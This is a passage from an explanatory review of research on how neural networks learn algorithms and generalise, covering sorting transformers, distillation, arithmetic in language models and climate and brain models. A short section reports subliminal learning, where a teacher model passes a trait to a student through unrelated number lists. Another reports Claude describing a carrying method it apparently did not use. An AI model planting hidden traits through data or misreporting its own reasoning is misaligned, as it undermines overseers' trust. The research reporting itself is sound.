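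In two-stage networks, the attention layers partly specialize in different gap sizes. With the second layer switched off, most of these networks still found the next number when it was only one higher, but failed at larger gaps. The researchers also forced each layer to attend to a number of their choice. When the true gap was 20 or more, redirecting the second layer almost always changed the output to the chosen number, while redirecting the first layer's direct contribution almost never did.

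At intermediate gaps, the layers seem to work together. The second layer attended most to the correct next number about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for the first. Gatmiry and colleagues propose that the first layer supplies an upper limit for the search. When the current number was 250 and they forced the first layer to attend to a larger number, the second layer's attention usually peaked between 250 and that larger number.

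### Steering the choice

The relative size of the two layers' starting weights can determine whether a network becomes two-stage, regardless of the seed. In one set of 100 runs, 26% of the networks were two-stage when both layers started with weights of the same typical size. Making the second layer's starting weights 30% larger raised this to 100%, and making the first layer's 20% larger reduced it to zero. A plausible reason is that the layer with larger weights receives larger updates at first and so learns the task before the other layer becomes useful.

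This is strong evidence that training on a target's outputs does not determine which procedure a network learns, because the target and the task were the same throughout. The architecture and the data also matter. With a range of 256 numbers, all the networks that represented each number with a vector of 32 values were two-stage, and none of those that used 80 values were. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 32 numbers got 89% of the positions right on fully consecutive lists. If their errors were independent, they would get about 3% of whole lists right. Those trained on lists of 64 numbers made no errors on fully consecutive lists. But longer training lists also contain fewer large gaps, and networks trained on them failed abruptly at smaller gaps than networks trained on short lists.

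The length failure also disappeared when each layer had two attention heads, even in networks with only one layer. Two stages are therefore not the only way to handle crowded lists, and practical transformers have many heads per layer. The experiment shows that hidden differences between equally accurate networks can matter, but it doesn't show that large models sort in either of these ways.

### Does the simpler solution generalise better?

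Many researchers expect networks to favour simple functions, and simple functions to generalise better. Good evidence supports the first part. For example, Goldblum and colleagues found that even untrained language models tend to produce simple outputs. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that on some simple variants of formal languages, transformers generalised almost perfectly while LSTMs did poorly, the reverse of the results on parity.

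*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes the preference for simplicity to a network's components. In its untrained transformers, ReLU produced the strongest bias towards simplicity, while tanh and sine functions produced a bias towards complexity. A bias towards simplicity can also make some targets harder to learn. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites work by Hahn and Rofin on the trouble transformers have learning sensitive functions, whose output changes easily when one input symbol changes. Parity is the most sensitive, since changing any bit reverses the answer.

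The sorting result counts against the second part, at least if the simpler solution is the one that uses fewer layers. Minimum-finding, in which the network only has to output the smallest number in a list, gave the opposite result. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same two-layer design on lists of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, this time allowing repeats. Again, only some of the networks used the second attention layer, but now those that didn't use it did better on longer lists.

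The two-stage networks went wrong when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. The single-stage networks had more trouble with repeated numbers. Suppose the minimum has an attention score of s₁, and n copies of the second-smallest number each have a score of s₂. The minimum receives more attention than all the copies together only if s₁ − s₂ exceeds ln n, which is about 2.3 for ten copies. A second layer may help create this margin.

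A third task was making change by repeatedly taking the largest coin that fits. Networks that relied more on the second layer tended to generalise better on this task too, but the relationship was weaker than in sorting.

Simplicity in this sense therefore does not predict which network will generalise. It is more useful to know whether the inputs each procedure gets wrong become more common in the new distribution. In both sorting and minimum-finding, this happened for only one procedure, the one that failed.

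These experiments do not directly test the view that the shortest description generalises best, because the number of layers a network uses does not measure the length of the rule it has learned. But the opening example, 0^n 1^n, showed that the shortest rule that fits the data can be a shortcut.

### Students that do not match their teachers

In distillation, a teacher network usually gives the student a probability for every possible answer, such as a 20% probability that a picture of a cat shows a dog. Distillation might therefore seem to leave less to chance than training on a sorting routine.

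Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured how often a student network and its teacher gave the same top answer on new images. When a small network learned to read handwritten digits from a teacher with the same architecture, agreement rose above 99%, given enough training images. Agreement stayed below 80% for ResNet-56, a larger image network, on photographs in 100 categories. That student also had the same architecture as its teacher, so some setting of its weights would have matched the teacher exactly.

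Agreement can also overstate how much a student has learned from its teacher, because two accurate networks agree on many inputs anyway. If one is right 75% of the time and another 95%, they must agree on at least 70% of inputs. As a control, Stanton and colleagues compared the original teacher with students trained on a separate teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

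More varied training images raised students' agreement with their teachers only slightly. Students did not fully match their teachers even on the images they trained on, which was a more basic problem. With a smaller network, ResNet-20, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000.

Stanton and colleagues then started the student at different points on the line between random weights and the teacher's final weights. If it started a quarter of the way along or less, it settled in a different basin and continued to disagree with the teacher. From about three-eighths of the way, it reached nearly 100% agreement. The student could therefore reach the matching weights only from a starting point close enough to them. Giving it the teacher's own starting weights did not help, as agreement on new images was 77.1% with them and 77.2% with random ones.

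Matching the teacher more closely does not always make a student more accurate. When both were single networks of the same design, students that matched less closely could be more accurate than their teachers. On small datasets, however, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from distillation, though none agreed completely.

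### Biases that pass to the student

A student that often disagrees with its teacher may still generalise more like it than a network trained without that teacher. Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020), in *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation*, tested this with the two kinds of image network from the stars-and-moons example, convolutional and fully connected. Only the convolutional kind has a built-in advantage with shifted objects. The researchers trained both kinds on ordinary handwritten digits, with and without a teacher, and tested them on resized or shifted digits, which no student had seen during training.

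| Student | Teacher | Ordinary digits | Resized | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | None | 98.5% | 79.4% | 37.3% |
| Fully connected | Fully connected | 98.5% | 83.9% | 39.5% |
| Fully connected | Convolutional | 98.8% | 90.4% | 51.0% |
| Convolutional | None | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% |
| Convolutional | Fully connected | 99.0% | 95.5% | 97.6% |

The convolutional teacher improved the fully connected student much more than a fully connected teacher did, so distillation alone does not explain the gain. The teacher's probabilities for ordinary digits evidently carried some information about how it would treat altered ones. The student closed about two-thirds of the gap between the two architectures on resized digits, but less than a quarter of it on shifted digits.

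In the last row of the table, a convolutional student trained on the outputs of a fully connected network got 97.6% of shifted digits right, while fully connected networks get only about 37%. On this test, the student's architecture mattered far more than its teacher's bias.

Abnar and colleagues found a smaller effect in language. Their models had to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are", where another noun comes between the subject and the verb. Averaged over sentences with different numbers of these distracting nouns, a transformer scored 91.9% without a teacher, 93.0% with an LSTM as its teacher and 89.6% with another transformer as its teacher. The LSTM scored 94.0% on its own.

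A sorting routine returns one correct list and no probabilities for the alternatives, so its outputs contain none of the graded information that may have helped these students. Merge sort and insertion sort also return the same lists, so an imitator cannot learn from those lists which of the two algorithms produced them.

### Putting a bias into the starting weights

If starting weights affect what a network learns, a researcher can choose them to favour the right solutions. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors*, tried to give an LSTM the preferences of a Bayesian learner built by Yang and Piantadosi. The learner works with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, and assigns a higher prior probability to languages with shorter definitions.

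McCoy and Griffiths sampled many languages from these preferences. In each round of training, they copied the network, trained the copy on some strings from one language and tested it on other strings from the same language. They then adjusted the original network's weights so that a new copy would learn that language better. This procedure, called meta-learning, produces a set of starting weights.

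They tested the resulting LSTM on 56 languages left out of this process. It needed about as few examples as the Bayesian learner, while an LSTM with ordinary starting weights needed about ten times as many. The two LSTMs had the same architecture and learned each new language in the same way, so the difference came from the starting weights. The method worked less well with transformers.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Tarshish et al., 2026) disputes that the network acquired the Bayesian learner's preferences. The original score covered only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. In one of the languages, 0^n 1^n written with letters, each extra pair of letters makes a string a third less likely. The 25 most frequent strings are therefore those with n up to 25, and all longer strings have a combined probability of only 0.004%.

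After training on 1,000 strings with n up to 16, the network scored perfectly, but it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to n = 38 and ended longer strings too early. The Bayesian learner had found the general rule, which works for every n. LSTMs can represent the necessary counter, so a lack of expressive power probably does not explain the failure.

In the same tests, after training on just ten strings, none with n above 4, the network predicted the end correctly up to n = 51. With 100,000 strings, it reached only 45. The starting weights apparently helped it to extrapolate a long way, even though it had not learned to count without limit.

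When Well and colleagues also trained the network for longer than the 6 to 15 passes McCoy and Griffiths had used, its predictions for new strings became worse, most clearly for languages with many different strings. A Bayesian learner's preference for short definitions applies throughout learning, whereas starting weights determine only where training begins, so further training can lead away from the solutions they favour.

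### Traits in unrelated numbers

A student can also pick up a trait from training data that never mention it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes 2025 experiments in which Cloud and colleagues told a language model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A second model trained on these continuations sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

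Shared starting weights could make such transfer possible. Suppose the teacher's weights equal the student's plus a small change d, and let J be the matrix that maps small changes in the weights to changes in the outputs for some input. The teacher's and student's outputs then differ by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of this direction with d is dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|², which is never negative. A small enough step to imitate the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or leaves the distance unchanged.

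The calculation requires the two sets of weights to be close. This may be why the teacher's starting weights did not help the student networks in Stanton and colleagues' experiments, because the teachers had moved far from those weights during training. The calculation also does not fully cover the experiment with cats, because the teacher's trait came from an instruction and not from a change in its weights.

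*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small adapter instead of all the weights. The study focuses on open models because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning, which makes the cause in the GPT models harder to establish. If this explanation is right, whether the same lists of numbers pass on a trait depends on how the researcher updates the student's weights.

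## Do language models run the algorithms they appear to know?

The networks in the previous section learned from targets that a researcher had chosen, whereas a language model learns mostly from text that people wrote for other purposes. That text contains many sums, decoded messages and finished proofs, but it seldom shows every step that led to them. Training on it rewards a model for predicting the answer by any means that works, whether column addition, a memorised example or a set of rough rules.

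### Improbable answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that such a model would do worse when the right answer is an improbable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should not matter. Their argument uses Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

P(input | output) measures how well a candidate output fits the input, and P(output) measures how common that output is. With a perfect measure of fit, every wrong candidate would score zero and P(output) would make no difference. A trained network's measure is imperfect, so several candidates score above zero, and the more common ones have an advantage. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a network calculates the two factors separately.

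They tested the prediction with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". One test question was whether some people were building a bridge "of their owl", and GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Suppose that, from the cipher alone, the model gives "owl" odds of nine to one over "own", but "own" is a thousand times as likely as "owl" in that sentence. The combined odds are then 1,000 to 9 for "own", a probability of about 99%.

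In the main experiment, the hidden messages were news sentences, the same sentences with some words replaced by unlikely ones, and shuffled versions that made no sense. Every message used a shift of 13, and the prompt explained the cipher. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the news sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones, although the decoding rule is the same for both.

McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on four such pairs.

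| Common task | Accuracy | Rare task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 1 | 82% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

The shift cipher results are the strongest evidence, because every shift was tested on the same 100 sentences. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common online, and under 3% on each of the other 22. The size of the shift cannot explain this, since GPT-4 did far worse on a shift of 2 than on shifts of 1 and 3. When it failed badly, it sometimes produced famous text instead, such as the start of Hamlet's soliloquy for one sentence with a shift of 10.

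A program that counted back through the alphabet would handle all 25 shifts equally well. GPT-4 did not when it answered directly, so it evidently was not running such a program. But McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for language models than others, not that the models are incapable of the harder ones. They used simple prompts and expected step-by-step prompting to raise the scores.

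### Ciphers on a reasoning model

A model that writes out its working could decode the cipher one letter at a time. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. o1-preview did much better than the older models, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

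The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared with o1, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. On lists of words that all began with the letter i, o1 sorted alphabetically much better than in reverse. On less probable sentences, it decoded text shifted by 13 letters better than text shifted by 12. It also wrote more reasoning for some rare tasks even when its accuracy was nearly the same. For example, it scored 100% at joining the first letters of words and 99.9% at joining the second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters.

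OpenAI did not show users o1's reasoning, so McCoy and colleagues could not see where the errors arose. They suggest that probability could affect both how the model writes each step and how it chooses between lines of reasoning. Writing out steps weakened the effect of probability but did not remove it. The o1 results date from 2024, so they do not show how well today's models decode ciphers.

### Multiplication as a graph

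Ciphers repeat the same short step for every letter. Multiplication also requires combining the results of many steps, and Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) used it in *Faith and Fate* to study how models do this. They represented each problem as a computation graph, in which every value is a node and arrows lead from a step's inputs to its result.

A simplified graph for 7 × 49 starts with the three digits 7, 4 and 9. The next layer contains 7 × 9 = 63 and 7 × 4 = 28. The 63 splits into a final digit of 3 and a carry of 6. Adding the carry to 28 gives 34, and joining 34 and 3 gives 343. The longest path from an input to the answer has four steps, so the graph has a depth of 4. Dividing its nine nodes by its depth gives 2.25, which Dziri and colleagues call the graph's average parallelism. Larger numbers make the graph deeper and wider. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit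 products, and multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25.

GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and its accuracy fell towards zero as the calculations got larger. One possible reason was too little training on multiplication, so Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it to write out the steps, and when they kept training it on questions and answers alone for the equivalent of 60 passes through the data.

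### Matching parts of the calculation

Dziri and colleagues argue that the models match pieces of a problem to pieces they have seen. To predict which shortcuts a model would find, they measured how much some input digits X reveal about an output digit Y:

relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. The ratio is 1 if X determines Y and 0 if X gives no information about Y. The last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their product, so that ratio is 1. The leading digits narrow down how the product can begin. For example, if one two-digit number begins with 4 and another with 7, their product lies between 2,800 and 3,871 and must begin with 2 or 3. The middle digits of the product depend on much more of the input.

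The models learned these relationships and often got parts of an answer right when the whole was wrong. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) also reports that models have particular trouble with middle digits. It cites 2024 work in which models got a product's first digit right more often than its last, even though the last is easier to calculate. So models do not always learn the simplest relationships best.

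Dziri and colleagues tested this more directly. They took each intermediate value in a model's working, together with everything it depended on, and counted how often that partial calculation occurred in the training data. The counts were higher for problems the model got right. Matching would produce this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence against a general procedure, because a network that had learned real multiplication imperfectly might also be more reliable on the steps that appeared most often in its training data.

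The model's written steps are stronger evidence of whether it ran the algorithm. Dziri and colleagues tested it on products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size they describe as absent from training, and 82.3% of its correct final answers followed steps that contained at least one error. If the model had calculated its answers from those steps, most of the errors should have made the answers wrong, so correct answers were poor evidence that it had followed the steps. The researchers suspect that many of the answers appeared in its original training text.

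### A bag of heuristics

Researchers can test these explanations more directly in models whose activations they can inspect. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, as they completed short problems such as "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B receives each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token rather than as separate digits.

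To find which components mattered, the researchers ran the model on one problem while replacing a single component's activation with its value from another problem. If the answer's probability changed a lot, the component was important. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic.

Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the probability of answers in that range. Others responded to properties such as whether the first number was even. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule and called the combination a "bag of heuristics".

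Together, such rules can produce an exact answer. Suppose one rule supports results from 150 to 180, another supports results that end in 8, and another supports results from 140 to 165. Only 158, the right answer to 226 − 68, gets support from all three. The wrong answer 168 gets support from two, so the model could output it if one of the rules that support 158 responded too weakly.

Switching off the neurons for one type of rule lowered the model's accuracy on problems that fitted the rule from 95% to an average of 66%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. The model still solved most of the problems that fitted the rule, as we would expect if several rules support each answer. Problems that the model got wrong matched more rules, on average, than those it got right, but the rules' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker.

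In the earliest copy of Pythia-6.9B saved during training that was good at arithmetic, the same kind of neurons already produced most of the correct answers, so these rules did not replace an earlier and better method. Nikankin and colleagues point out that people chose the categories of rule, which may not be the most natural ones for the model. They also warn that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

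### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. The model used two paths in parallel, one to estimate the size of the answer and one to work out its last digit.

On the approximate path, some components represented 36 as a number near 36, and 59 as a number near 60. These activated another component that represented a sum near 92. On the other path, components represented a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. These activated the equivalent of an entry in an addition table, which gave a sum ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so combining the two paths gives 95.

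This method needs no separate carry. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so the estimate can be wrong by almost 5 without changing the answer. An estimate of 89 would be too low and lead to 85. Answers that are wrong for this reason have the right last digit but are off by a multiple of ten.

The model also used its last-digit table when the sum was not written out. The component for 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. The year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers substituted the component for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model had therefore learned a reusable step of column addition, but not the whole algorithm.

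When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing them in one pass. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so it does not rule out that the model also did something like carrying. Still, the finding is a reason not to accept the model's explanation as evidence of its method.

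Combining an estimate with a table works for two-digit sums if the estimate is close enough, but the method does not extend easily to long numbers. If the table gives only the last digit of a ten-digit sum, the estimate still has to be within 5 of the answer, an error of less than one part in a hundred million. A model would instead need to work out each digit of the answer and handle the carries between them.

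### Attention on longer inputs

A model may also have learned a suitable procedure for short inputs but fail to apply it to longer ones. *Attend or Perish* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, on step-by-step tasks. It recorded which earlier tokens the model needs for each token of its answer, and measured the share of attention that went to them. For example, any method of adding a column of digits has to use the digits in that column.

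| Task | Accuracy, familiar lengths | Accuracy, longer inputs | Attention share, familiar | Attention share, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 96.9% | 1.6% | 13.8% | 7.8% |
| Multiplication | 86% | 0% | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| Reversing a string | 95.8% | 53.8% | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| Remembering bits | 100% | 99.2% | 18.5% | 14.6% |

For addition, the familiar numbers had one to four digits and the longer ones had five to ten. The format made the task easier, because each digit was a separate token and the model wrote the answer starting from the last digit. The study concludes that the model appeared to use a correct algorithm on familiar inputs but could not keep its attention on the right tokens in longer ones.

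The evidence for a correct algorithm is weak, since even on familiar inputs most of the attention went to unnecessary tokens. Part of the decline could also come from attention spreading over more tokens, so it is more informative to compare longer strings with each other. When the model reversed these correctly, 4.6% of its attention went to the necessary tokens, compared with 2.4% when it failed. On the memory task, however, the necessary tokens received about twice as much attention when the model made errors as when it answered correctly, so lost attention may explain some failures but cannot explain all of them.

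### What has improved by 2026

Models can now solve many of the problems that GPT-4 got wrong in 2023. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models get over 90% of three-digit multiplications right without written reasoning. Frontier models still can't do five-digit multiplications without writing out their working. The number of digits at which direct answers fail has therefore risen by about two.

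Written reasoning makes a much larger difference. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared the same models at different reasoning settings and counted an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right.

| Model and reasoning setting | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 76.6% | 14.2% | 6.6% |
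| GPT-5, maximal | 98.4% | 97.8% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek v3.1, none | 74.6% | 20.2% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek v3.1, maximal | 92.4% | 63.6% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, minimal | 82.2% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, maximal | 91.0% | 42.2% | 48.0% |

With little or no reasoning, GPT-5 was no better at multiplication than the other two models, so its advantage came from how it used the extra steps. These results support the view that writing out steps corrects many of the errors caused by imitating an algorithm. However, the improvement depends heavily on the model, since Gemini's score only doubled.

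Longer numbers still cause errors. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy on multiplications of up to eight digits, smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four, and all of them failed at 15. The frontier models presumably wrote out some working, given the five-digit limit on direct answers. Addition is easier, but most models in *AI-rithmetic* (2026) already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. The paper tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on random numbers of up to 100 digits.

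In most of the wrong sums, the model had either mishandled a carry or misaligned the digits. These two errors accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. The misalignment is consistent with the trouble that Zhou and colleagues' small transformers had finding an exact position in a long string.

The one exception to the decline with length was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually solved the sum with a short Python script. For a user who only needs the answer, code execution largely solves the problem of long arithmetic.

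The frontier models named in these studies date from 2025, so the newest models may handle longer numbers. The lengths at which accuracy falls have changed quickly and are a poor guide to permanent limits.

### What the remaining errors reveal

Wrong answers can hint at how models calculate. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) analysed multiplication in Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. The smaller models were more often right on products that appear frequently in a large collection of web text, which suggests memorisation. In larger models this link was weaker, and wrong answers more often had the correct last digit.

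The study interprets such near-misses as indirect evidence that the model does something like long multiplication, in which a person might get one carry wrong. But combining an exact last digit with a rough estimate, as Claude does when adding, would produce the same errors. Near-misses are evidence against pure memorisation, but they don't show which of these methods the model uses.

*Close enough?* (2026) found that when a small model got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit was still correctly odd or even 94% of the time, compared with about 45% expected by chance. The figure was 91% for the hundreds digit in three-digit multiplications, where the model got only 26.5% of answers right. The model had evidently calculated something about those digits without calculating their values.

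Gemma, a model of similar size, did not show this pattern, although it also reads numbers one digit at a time, so the way a model receives digits does not by itself determine how it multiplies them. A larger Qwen3.5 model was also less accurate than a smaller one on these problems. As with the sorting networks, similar training can lead to different methods, and a higher score does not show which method is better.

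### People use shortcuts too

One objection is that people also estimate, rely on memorised tables and make slips, yet nobody concludes that they cannot add. This is partly right, since some of the comparisons are unfair to the models. A person who reliably multiplies three-digit numbers usually does it on paper. The equivalent for a model is an answer with written working, and by that standard GPT-5 does well. Few people could match current models at multiplying three-digit numbers in their heads.

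People and GPT-4 may still make errors for different reasons. Someone who decodes a shift of 13 by counting through the alphabet can decode a shift of 2 the same way, probably with fewer mistakes. GPT-4 could decode shifts of 1 and 3 but not 2, which is hard to explain as careless counting. Replacing "owl" with "own" is weaker evidence of a difference, since people also misread unlikely words as likely ones.

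A person who knows the full procedure can also return to it when a shortcut seems doubtful. Reasoning models now do something similar when they write out a calculation or run code. Whether a model "knows" an algorithm therefore depends on the conditions. The same model may use rough rules when it answers immediately and a much more systematic method when it can work through the steps.

Rough rules can also be reliable over a wide range. Suppose a rule adds each column correctly but uses only the two columns to its right to decide whether a carry arrives. If the nearer column adds up to 10 or more before any carry, a carry must arrive, and if it adds up to 8 or less, none can. If it adds up to exactly 9, the answer depends on the next column, and if that also adds up to 9, the rule adds no carry. With random digits, a column adds up to 9 one time in ten, so both do one time in a hundred. The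 table gives the share of random sums that this rule gets right, and the share for a version that uses five columns.

| Digits in each number | Looking two columns ahead | Looking five columns ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.1% | 100% |
| 20 | 92% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 64% | 99.96% |

For most purposes, the five-column rule is as good as real addition. It would pass almost any test made of random sums, including sums far longer than its designer had tried. A system that uses a heuristic instead of the full algorithm therefore won't necessarily fail on longer inputs.

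But a rule with a high average accuracy can still get certain inputs wrong every time, as with the rules for 0^n 1^n. The two-column rule gives 2,345 + 1,657 as 3,002 instead of 4,002. The tens and hundreds each add up to 9, so the rule misses the carry from the ones column when it works out the thousands digit. Anyone who knows the rule can predict which sums it will get wrong, but nobody has a comparable description of how a large language model adds.

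## Can failures be foreseen? Brains, people and climate models

Researchers rarely know the rule a network has learned, so they need something they can measure beforehand to foresee its failures. One theoretical approach, the RASP-L conjecture, predicts from a task's shortest program whether a transformer will handle longer inputs. But nobody can write such a program for a brain, and some simulations are too slow to run as often as scientists would like. Correct answers for unfamiliar inputs are scarce in these cases, so a reliable warning sign would be especially useful.

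### Emulators of the atmosphere

A climate model divides the atmosphere into large cells and calculates how heat, air and moisture move between them. Clouds are much smaller than the cells, so some models run a second, finer simulation inside each column of cells. This takes a lot of computation. An emulator is a network that learns to reproduce the finer simulation's outputs with less computation.

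Emulators learn from the present climate, but scientists want to use them for future ones. Nobody can yet check an emulator against future weather, so Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, used seasons as a substitute for different climates. The laws of physics are the same in every season, but the inputs differ. They trained each emulator on one season in one region, then tested it on the other three seasons in the same region. Seven network designs, four regions, four training seasons and three random seeds gave 336 networks and 1,008 out-of-distribution tests. Each network received 1,399 numbers describing a column of air and predicted 308 outputs, such as rainfall, rates of warming and changes in wind.

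To measure how different two seasons are, they used the energy distance. If X and X′ are random inputs from one season, and Y and Y′ are random inputs from the other, then

energy distance = 2 × average |X − Y| − average |X − X′| − average |Y − Y′|.

Suppose temperature is the only input, and it is 0 or 2 degrees equally often in one season and 10 or 12 degrees equally often in the other. Two random inputs differ on average by 10 degrees if they come from different seasons and by 1 degree if they come from the same season. The energy distance is therefore 20 − 1 − 1 = 18. For two identical seasons, it is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The calculation uses only inputs, so a researcher can do it before running the computationally intensive simulation on any of them.

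Some seasons are harder to predict than others, whatever the training data. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues therefore calculated a relative error, dividing each emulator's error by that of an emulator of the same design trained on the test season. A relative error of 2 means training on a different season doubled the error.

The relative error tended to rise with the energy distance in every region, for every group of outputs and for every network design. The correlations between the distance and the logarithm of the relative error ranged from 0.21, for emulators trained on September to November, to 0.57, for the northern mid-latitudes. A straight line based on distance therefore accounts for between 4% and 32% of the variation in that logarithm, so distance would be a poor guide to the error in any single test. The 1,008 tests also provide less evidence than 1,008 independent tests would. Each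 region has only six pairs of seasons, so the tests cover at most 24 different distances.

### When a more distant season is easier

Emulators trained on data from December to February, or from June to August, predicted radiation at the ground better for March to May than for September to November, even though March to May was farther from both training seasons by energy distance.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues explain this by which inputs affect each output. The heat that the atmosphere radiates towards the ground depends mainly on air temperature and humidity, and March to May is closer to December to February in these inputs than September to November is. The sunlight that the ground absorbs depends strongly on how much sunlight arrives, and March to May is closer to June to August in that input. The energy distance includes all the inputs, even the many that barely affect the output in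 question.

The relative error sometimes fell below 1, meaning that an emulator did better on an unfamiliar season than one trained on that season. This happened mainly with changes in the amount of cloud water and ice. For these changes, the September to November values cover most of the June to August range and extend beyond it, so they were better training data for June to August than that season's own values.

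The same shift can also affect two models very differently. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues compared standard networks that predict radiation at the ground with a set of physical formulas that had only 38 adjustable numbers. The formulas were less accurate on the training season, but their relative error rose much less in other seasons. A network with separate parts for clear and cloudy skies kept more of its accuracy than the standard networks and predicted the training season better than the formulas did. All these models were tested on the same seasons, so distance from the training data could not by itself have predicted which would fail most.

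Stanley-Clamp and colleagues also tested whether a change of season is a good substitute for a change of climate. They trained up to 200 small networks to predict monthly rainfall from temperature, moisture and air pressure patterns. The networks that performed better after a change of season also tended to perform better when trained on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025. This relationship was statistically significant in three of four regions. In the fourth, the climate shift was too weak to separate good networks from bad ones. The results support using seasonal change as a substitute for four decades of climate change when predicting rainfall, but the test did not include the cloud emulators or a much warmer future.

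### Brain activity during a video game

Brain researchers also train models to predict the outputs of a system they cannot write down. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, which rises and falls with the activity of nearby neurons. An encoding model predicts these measurements from what the person sees, hears or does.

In *Brittle Brain Encoding*, Harel, Paugam and colleagues (2025) used 84 hours of brain scans from five people playing the video game Super Mario Bros. They compared three sources of information about the game: the activity inside a small network trained to play it, the activity inside an untrained copy of that network, and the contents of the game console's memory. In each case, they used a linear formula to predict brain activity from the information.

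On new recordings of the 20 levels used for fitting, all three models explained about 30% of the variation in the best-predicted brain regions, with the trained network slightly ahead. On two new levels, all three did much worse, and for most participants the drop was larger than any difference between the models.

A games console stores a complete description of the game, but not in a form that resembles a brain. It still succeeded on familiar levels, so a good score on those levels is weak evidence about the mechanism. The formulas may have failed on new levels because they had learned what usually happens in the brain at particular places in particular levels. The study did not test this, and two new levels are too few to tell which features of a level cause the failure.

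### Unfamiliar films

The Algonauts 2025 challenge tested brain models on a wider range of material. Teams received fMRI recordings of four people watching about 55 hours of the television series *Friends* and four films. Their models then had to predict the same people's brain activity during a new season of *Friends* and six unfamiliar films. The predictions for the six films decided the winners. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured activity, averaged over 1,000 brain regions.

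The winning model, from *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025), scored 0.3195 on the new season and an average of 0.2146 on the films.

| Test material | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *Friends*, season 7 | Familiar series | 0.3195 |
| *Pulp Fiction* | Crime film | 0.2604 |
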